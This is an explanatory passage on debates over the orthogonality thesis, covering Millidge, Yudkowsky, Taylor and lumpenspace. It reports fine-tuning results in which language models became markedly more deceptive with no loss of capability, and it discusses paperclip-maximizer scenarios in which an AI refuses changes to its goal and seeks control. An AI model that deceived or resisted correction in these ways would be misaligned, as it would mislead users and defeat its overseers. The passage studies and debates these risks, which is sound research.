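The last column is less reassuring. Qwen3-8B gained a point in capability, but the share of its answers that made sense fell by more than 25 percentage points, serious damage that the capability tests missed. Domingues and colleagues think this is a side effect of fine-tuning rather than a sign of misalignment. Both columns compare each model with itself before fine-tuning, so they include any harm that training on innocent data would also have done. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

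Gemma-4-31B may be the most informative model here. Its overall shift was small, but its shift in deception was 0.425, which would raise the deception rate of a model that had deceived in half of the test cases to about 71 percent. Its capability and coherence stayed almost the same, so at least one disposition got much worse without any noticeable loss of ability. Qwen3.8-27B also kept its abilities, but that is weak evidence because its behavior didn't change. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached too little of that model's unusual architecture.

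The evidence that dispositions are linked to one another is stronger. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code shifted discrimination by an average of 0.18, and fine-tuning on bad mathematics shifted deception by an average of 0.31. But the dispositions don't all move together. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on a common eight-question test for misalignment. In 68 percent of these pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behavior. Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning causes these shifts. Some believe that it strengthens a misaligned character already latent in the model, while others point to the intentions implied by the data or to the training process itself.

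A developer therefore can't count on replacing one disposition without changing others, whereas an engineer could replace a navigation system's scoring rule and leave the rest of the system unchanged. This fits Millidge's conclusion about learned systems but doesn't support his explanation, because these models' dispositions were linked even though the models didn't have to remain adaptable to other goals.

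## Replies in defense of the orthogonality thesis

### One agent's goals and the range of possible agents

Most of the people who objected to Millidge's essay accepted his account of efficiency but disputed his opening description of the orthogonality thesis. A commenter on LessWrong explained that, under the thesis, intelligence and goals need not be tied together, though they can be. On this reading, a mind in which they are thoroughly entangled is not a counterexample. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another commenter argued that even if it were safe to mix and match the parts of a crude industrial control system and a smart, friendly AI, a smart control system built another way might still turn everybody into paperclips.

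Yudkowsky had already allowed for designs, such as AIXI-tl, that accept only some goals. The learned policies that Millidge describes would be further examples, and they do not contradict the thesis.

One LessWrong commenter rejected Millidge's use of the term "orthogonality" but agreed with the substance of the post. The commenter wrote that the thesis doesn't require agents with different goals to be identical except for a small data structure labeled "goals", and that they need have nothing in common. The commenter compared two agents with equal computing power, one with a use for metallurgy and the other with a use for prime numbers. Each will almost certainly know more about its own subject, although this knowledge belongs to the world model and not to the policy. Swapping their world models would therefore make both agents worse, as Millidge's argument implies. But the thesis only requires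 each agent to be very good at pursuing the goal it has, and both are.

The best answer to these replies is that a claim about possible agents may have little to do with the agents people build. A commenter on *Emergent Morality in AI Weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* grants that some architecture may be able to take any goal, but thinks this has limited relevance to the architectures that arise in practice. Someone can make this objection while accepting that the thesis is true, because it concerns how much the thesis matters.

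### Whether a fixed, strange goal is expensive

Millidge's reasoning can even support the thesis, because it implies that a machine that only ever makes paperclips is a specialist that needs relatively few resources. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, aliens pay people to make paperclips. These people use runtime flexibility, since they normally pursue other things and switch when the offer arrives. If that flexibility takes a lot of resources, they are carrying knowledge and habits of mind that a dedicated paperclip maker could do without. The strong form of the thesis requires only that the dedicated agent can do at least as well as the paid one, which becomes easier the more resources flexibility takes.

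An agent that wants to make paperclips on a large scale may need to find iron ore this week and negotiate a contract the next. Each of these subgoals works much like a new reward function for whatever part of the agent pursues it, so a single stored habit won't be enough. Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximizer to do science, or pretend to be nice, "for now", without curiosity or kindness among its final goals. Such an agent would need much of the flexibility that Millidge calls expensive after all, but so would an agent that wanted to cure every disease. The need for flexibility comes from the goal's ambition, and under the strong form of the orthogonality thesis it is already part of the goal's difficulty.

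Some goals may also be too complicated for an agent to represent. In the discussion of *Beliefs Are Chosen To Serve Goals*, a critic took this to refute the thesis, and a commenter answered that a goal's conceptual complexity is part of how tractable it is. The critic could reply that an agent is always simpler than its world, so greater intelligence will never make every goal tractable. That excludes some very complicated goals, but not the goal of making paperclips.

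Yudkowsky also says the thesis would be in difficulty if agents had special trouble ensuring that they kept pursuing paperclips, while agents devoted to the welfare of all sapient life had no such trouble. He doesn't expect this, because an agent judges changes to itself by its present goal. A paperclip maximizer would refuse a change that led to fewer paperclips, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. Millidge's essay contains nothing about the difficulty of keeping a goal.

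### From possible to likely

Another LessWrong commenter thought that dangerous AI would be the default even if only a very weak form of the thesis were true. The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum was about how weak the thesis could be. The commenter who had used the control system example started it, and took the thesis, as Bostrom does, to be only about which agents are possible. In a footnote, the commenter added that people who predict catastrophe usually mean the stronger claim that a typical AI made by humans won't have recognizably human values.

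A skeptic replied that the thesis was then trivially true. It requires only that no law of physics forbids an AGI with a given goal, and it doesn't show that all goals are equally likely or that an AGI will have goals at all. The skeptic wrote that in practice people use the thesis to tell a story in which a dumb AI has a silly goal, such as building squiggles, and keeps it as its intelligence grows enormously, with disastrous results. That might not happen if goals and ability are correlated. An AI might have to give up part of its original goal to become smarter, or only AIs with certain kinds of goals might succeed in improving themselves.

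The defender had in mind a different scenario, in which an AI starts with a useful goal and its growing intelligence shifts that goal slightly. Goals compatible with human life are like a thin thread through an immense space of possible goals, so almost any shift leads off the thread. Whether goals can shift in every direction or only in a few matters little, unless all the possible shifts happen to run along the thread.

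This argument depends on the shape of the set of acceptable goals. Suppose that goals can vary in 1,000 independent ways and that the acceptable ones lie on a straight line. If training moves a goal from that line by a distance of 1 in a random direction, the goal typically ends up more than 0.99 away from the line, because very little of the movement is along it. If the acceptable goals instead fill a ball of radius 2 around the starting point, the same shift leaves the goal inside. The defender accepted that the argument would fail if human values were "large and fuzzily full-dimensional", like the ball, but neither side had evidence about the shape.

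The skeptic conceded that this was probably the strongest version of the argument, but thought that the story about silly goals was more common in introductory texts. The skeptic also suggested that ability and acceptable values might become correlated if AI improves very slowly, doesn't deceive people, and gets deleted whenever it tries to do something misaligned, because this would select for friendliness. But the skeptic mainly doubted that a misaligned AI has to be deadly. For example, one that wanted above all to shut itself down would be misaligned but harmless.

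If goals tend to change as an AI becomes more capable, the squiggle builder becomes less plausible, but the defender's story depends on that kind of change. Entanglement between goals and intelligence would therefore help the skeptic's case only if it moved goals toward ones acceptable to people.

A critic writing at greater length on the same forum, about ten years after Bostrom introduced the term, accuses advocates of switching between three claims. The modest claim is that almost any goal could be combined with high intelligence. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and the strongest is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so friendly AI is extremely unlikely. According to the critic, people defend the modest claim when challenged but reason from the stronger ones the rest of the time. The word "orthogonal" contributes to this because many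 people take it to mean "uncorrelated".

The critic ran two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals. In the other, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The critic admits that some people in the first poll may have understood "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", and that an early comment may have influenced the second. The polls are weak evidence of how common the mistake is, but they suggest that readers disagree about what the thesis means.

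Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, defended the step from possible to likely in a comment that the critic quotes. He asked why anyone should expect to hit acceptable goals without a specific reason if they are a tiny part of an enormous space. The critic offers several possible reasons. Nearly all developers are aiming for goals that humans can live with, and that may be about as easy as aiming for anything else. Copying evolved brains may be the most practical way to build a general AI, and the copies would have familiar motives. The critic claims only that arguments about possibility can't settle the question, not that any of this is likely. Bostrom's view that simple goals would be easier to build in is itself a claim about how goals and intelligence will be related in practice.

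Millidge's criticism is fair when applied to people who infer a high probability of disaster from the thesis alone. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's stated reasons for caring about the thesis. He uses it to argue that people could build a nice AI and that, if they fail, the AI won't automatically decide to be nice. Neither claim includes a probability. Estimating the danger also requires evidence about how training shapes goals, which neither Millidge's essay nor the thesis provides.

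### Entanglement can make AI more dangerous

One LessWrong commenter found Millidge's argument stronger than the orthogonality thesis because it was empirical, but didn't think it implied that alignment would be easy. The commenter reasoned that an agent readily takes on goals close to what it was trained to do and resists others. A chatbot would be easy to align with friendly banter and hard to align with seeking power, while the reverse would be true of an agent trained to win long games. Alignment would then get harder as developers moved from chatbots to agents trained to plan far ahead.

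Another commenter thought foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, were more flexible. In the commenter's view, these models can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which means roughly any goal a human might have. The commenter thought this was most true before developers trained a model on the outcomes of its actions, and guessed that some flexibility would remain afterward.

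This kind of flexibility is narrower than Millidge's runtime orthogonality but wide enough to be dangerous, since the goals humans plausibly have include fraud and revenge. The fine-tuned language models that became more deceptive with almost no loss of ability are consistent with this flexibility. The comment about game players is harder to judge, because a program that plays only chess may learn nothing about power outside the game. The prediction therefore depends on how closely the training resembles situations in which money or control over people helps.

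### The obliqueness thesis

Some writers go further than Millidge and attack the thesis itself. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (September 2024), Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues mainly against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. She rejects both the "orthogonal" view that goals are independent of intelligence and the "diagonal" view that they converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks goals tend to change as agents become more intelligent, without all becoming the same, and that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed.

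One of Taylor's arguments starts from the limits of computation. An ideal agent would assign exact probabilities to everything, update them perfectly on new evidence, and always choose the action with the highest expected utility. In a complex world this takes far too much computation, so real agents only approximate it. An unintelligent agent may have circular preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a cent for each swap and end up with what it started with, three cents poorer. Smarter agents will tend to get rid of such preferences. She concludes that some kinds of values fit awkwardly with high intelligence and others with low intelligence.

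That constraint is real, but it applies to the form of an agent's preferences, not their content. Wanting as many paperclips as possible is consistent, and so is wanting as many staples as possible. Taylor herself thinks agents like a paperclip maximizer are probably possible.

She also argues that observers can't always separate beliefs from values. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a jam on the motorway. The motorway scores −20 without a jam and −60 with one, for an average of −30, while the back road scores −40 either way, so the driver takes the motorway. Now suppose the driver's odds of a jam double, which raises its probability to 40 percent, and both routes' scores in a jam are halved. The averages become −24 for the motorway and −32 for the back road, so the driver still takes the motorway. This scaling preserves the ranking of any set of routes, so nobody could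 tell from the choices alone whether the driver expects more jams or minds them less. Taylor infers that if beliefs aren't independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and she is right, because beliefs and values may still be separate inside the agent. A navigation system, for example, stores its map separately from its scoring rule.

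Taylor's point about complexity comes closest to the claim that people mistakenly attribute to Millidge, that some goals are easier than others to combine with intelligence. She takes the strong form to mean that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a description of its goal. But a goal that reuses concepts the mind already has needs less extra code, so some combinations are shorter than that sum, which she counts against the strong form. Yudkowsky's wording, however, rules out only added complexity, and reuse reduces complexity. Reuse also can't shorten the program by more than the length of the goal's description, which is short for paperclips. The difference could still matter in training if learning tends to find shorter programs first.

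A commenter argued that alignment remains as important as ever so long as superintelligent agents don't all end up with the same values. Taylor disagreed in part, because she believes people have less influence over the outcome than is usually assumed and doubts that anyone can align a superintelligence with current human values. She roughly guessed that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, where 90 would be fully orthogonal. A commenter suggested 60. Taylor admitted that she didn't know exactly what question she was answering with her own number.

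### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by a writer who uses the name lumpenspace, develops Taylor's view in a direction suggested by the philosopher Nick Land. Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist. The essay argues against "empirical orthogonality", the idea that such goals would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. Lumpenspace expects agents that value intelligence itself to outcompete the rest, so the natural endpoint would be ever more intelligence rather than human morality or paperclips.

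Unlike Millidge's, the essay's argument about cost applies to an agent that keeps one goal. As a paperclip maximizer's understanding of physics deepens, it has to keep working out what its old, human-scale idea of a paperclip refers to. It must also keep caring about paperclips after discovering that the goal is an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Lumpenspace doesn't think any of this is impossible, but thinks it would handicap the maximizer against rivals without that burden.

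Commenters disputed whether intelligence is exempt from this problem. One noted that intelligence, like mathematics, can grow in endlessly many directions, so an agent that wanted "more intelligence" would also have to keep deciding what that meant. Another pointed out that thinking uses energy, so selection works against being smarter than necessary. In the worst case, simple self-copying probes might spread through space and consume everything, with no goal beyond spreading. Taylor replied that intelligence also brings in resources and that the winners would probably combine simple and sophisticated agents. The essay doesn't estimate how much an agent loses by keeping a goal or gains from extra intelligence, and its conclusion depends on both.

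Lumpenspace regards lock-in as the strongest objection. An AI with a stupid goal might need to win only once if it could then stop any rival from arising. The essay's answer is that keeping permanent control would itself be hard and would continue to reward intelligence. But a paperclip maximizer could become more intelligent to keep control without changing its goal, just as Yudkowsky expects it to pursue science as a means to making paperclips.

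The most direct defense came from a commenter who argued that even the strong form of the thesis concerns minds designed from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence, not minds grown through training or found through competition. The commenter wrote that some goals are obviously more likely than others to emerge from competition, and that this is consistent with the thesis. Lumpenspace replied that under the strong thesis, intelligence and goals are orthogonal, and that this was the claim being criticized. Another participant advised keeping "empirical orthogonality" as a separate term, because the essay used it once and then went back to "strong orthogonality", even in the title.

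The defense works against the argument from competition, but it doesn't fully answer the argument about the difficulty of keeping a goal, because Yudkowsky agrees that special difficulty in continuing to pursue a goal would count against the thesis. If a paperclip maximizer had to devote substantial resources to preserving its goal even with no rivals, while agents with other goals did not, the strong form of the thesis would be false. Lumpenspace offers reasons to expect that preserving a goal would take some resources, but no evidence that it would take many. Lumpenspace does name observations that would count against the essay's view, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.

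### The method and the target of alignment

In April 2023, a month after *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge published a long essay on how the brain produces human values. He writes that alignment researchers commonly plan to work out how to align an AGI with any goal at all before working out what human values are. He says this plan draws on the orthogonality thesis but "is not implied by it". He thinks the plan is mistaken because the method of alignment and its target "do not always cleanly decouple", so knowing more about the target could help researchers find a better or easier method.

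In his account, human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and culture. They affect behavior partly through habits that were rewarded in the past and partly through slower, deliberate planning. Because the habits come from amortized optimization, they needn't form one consistent goal. This would explain why people contradict themselves, act against their stated values, and sometimes change those values after a conversation.

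If Millidge is right, a method designed to give an AI one fixed reward function might suit human values poorly, and researchers might do better to study how learned concepts come to guide action. He also takes humans as proof that a generally intelligent agent can be aligned to some degree with a moral code. He calls the account speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects", but believes its core is true.
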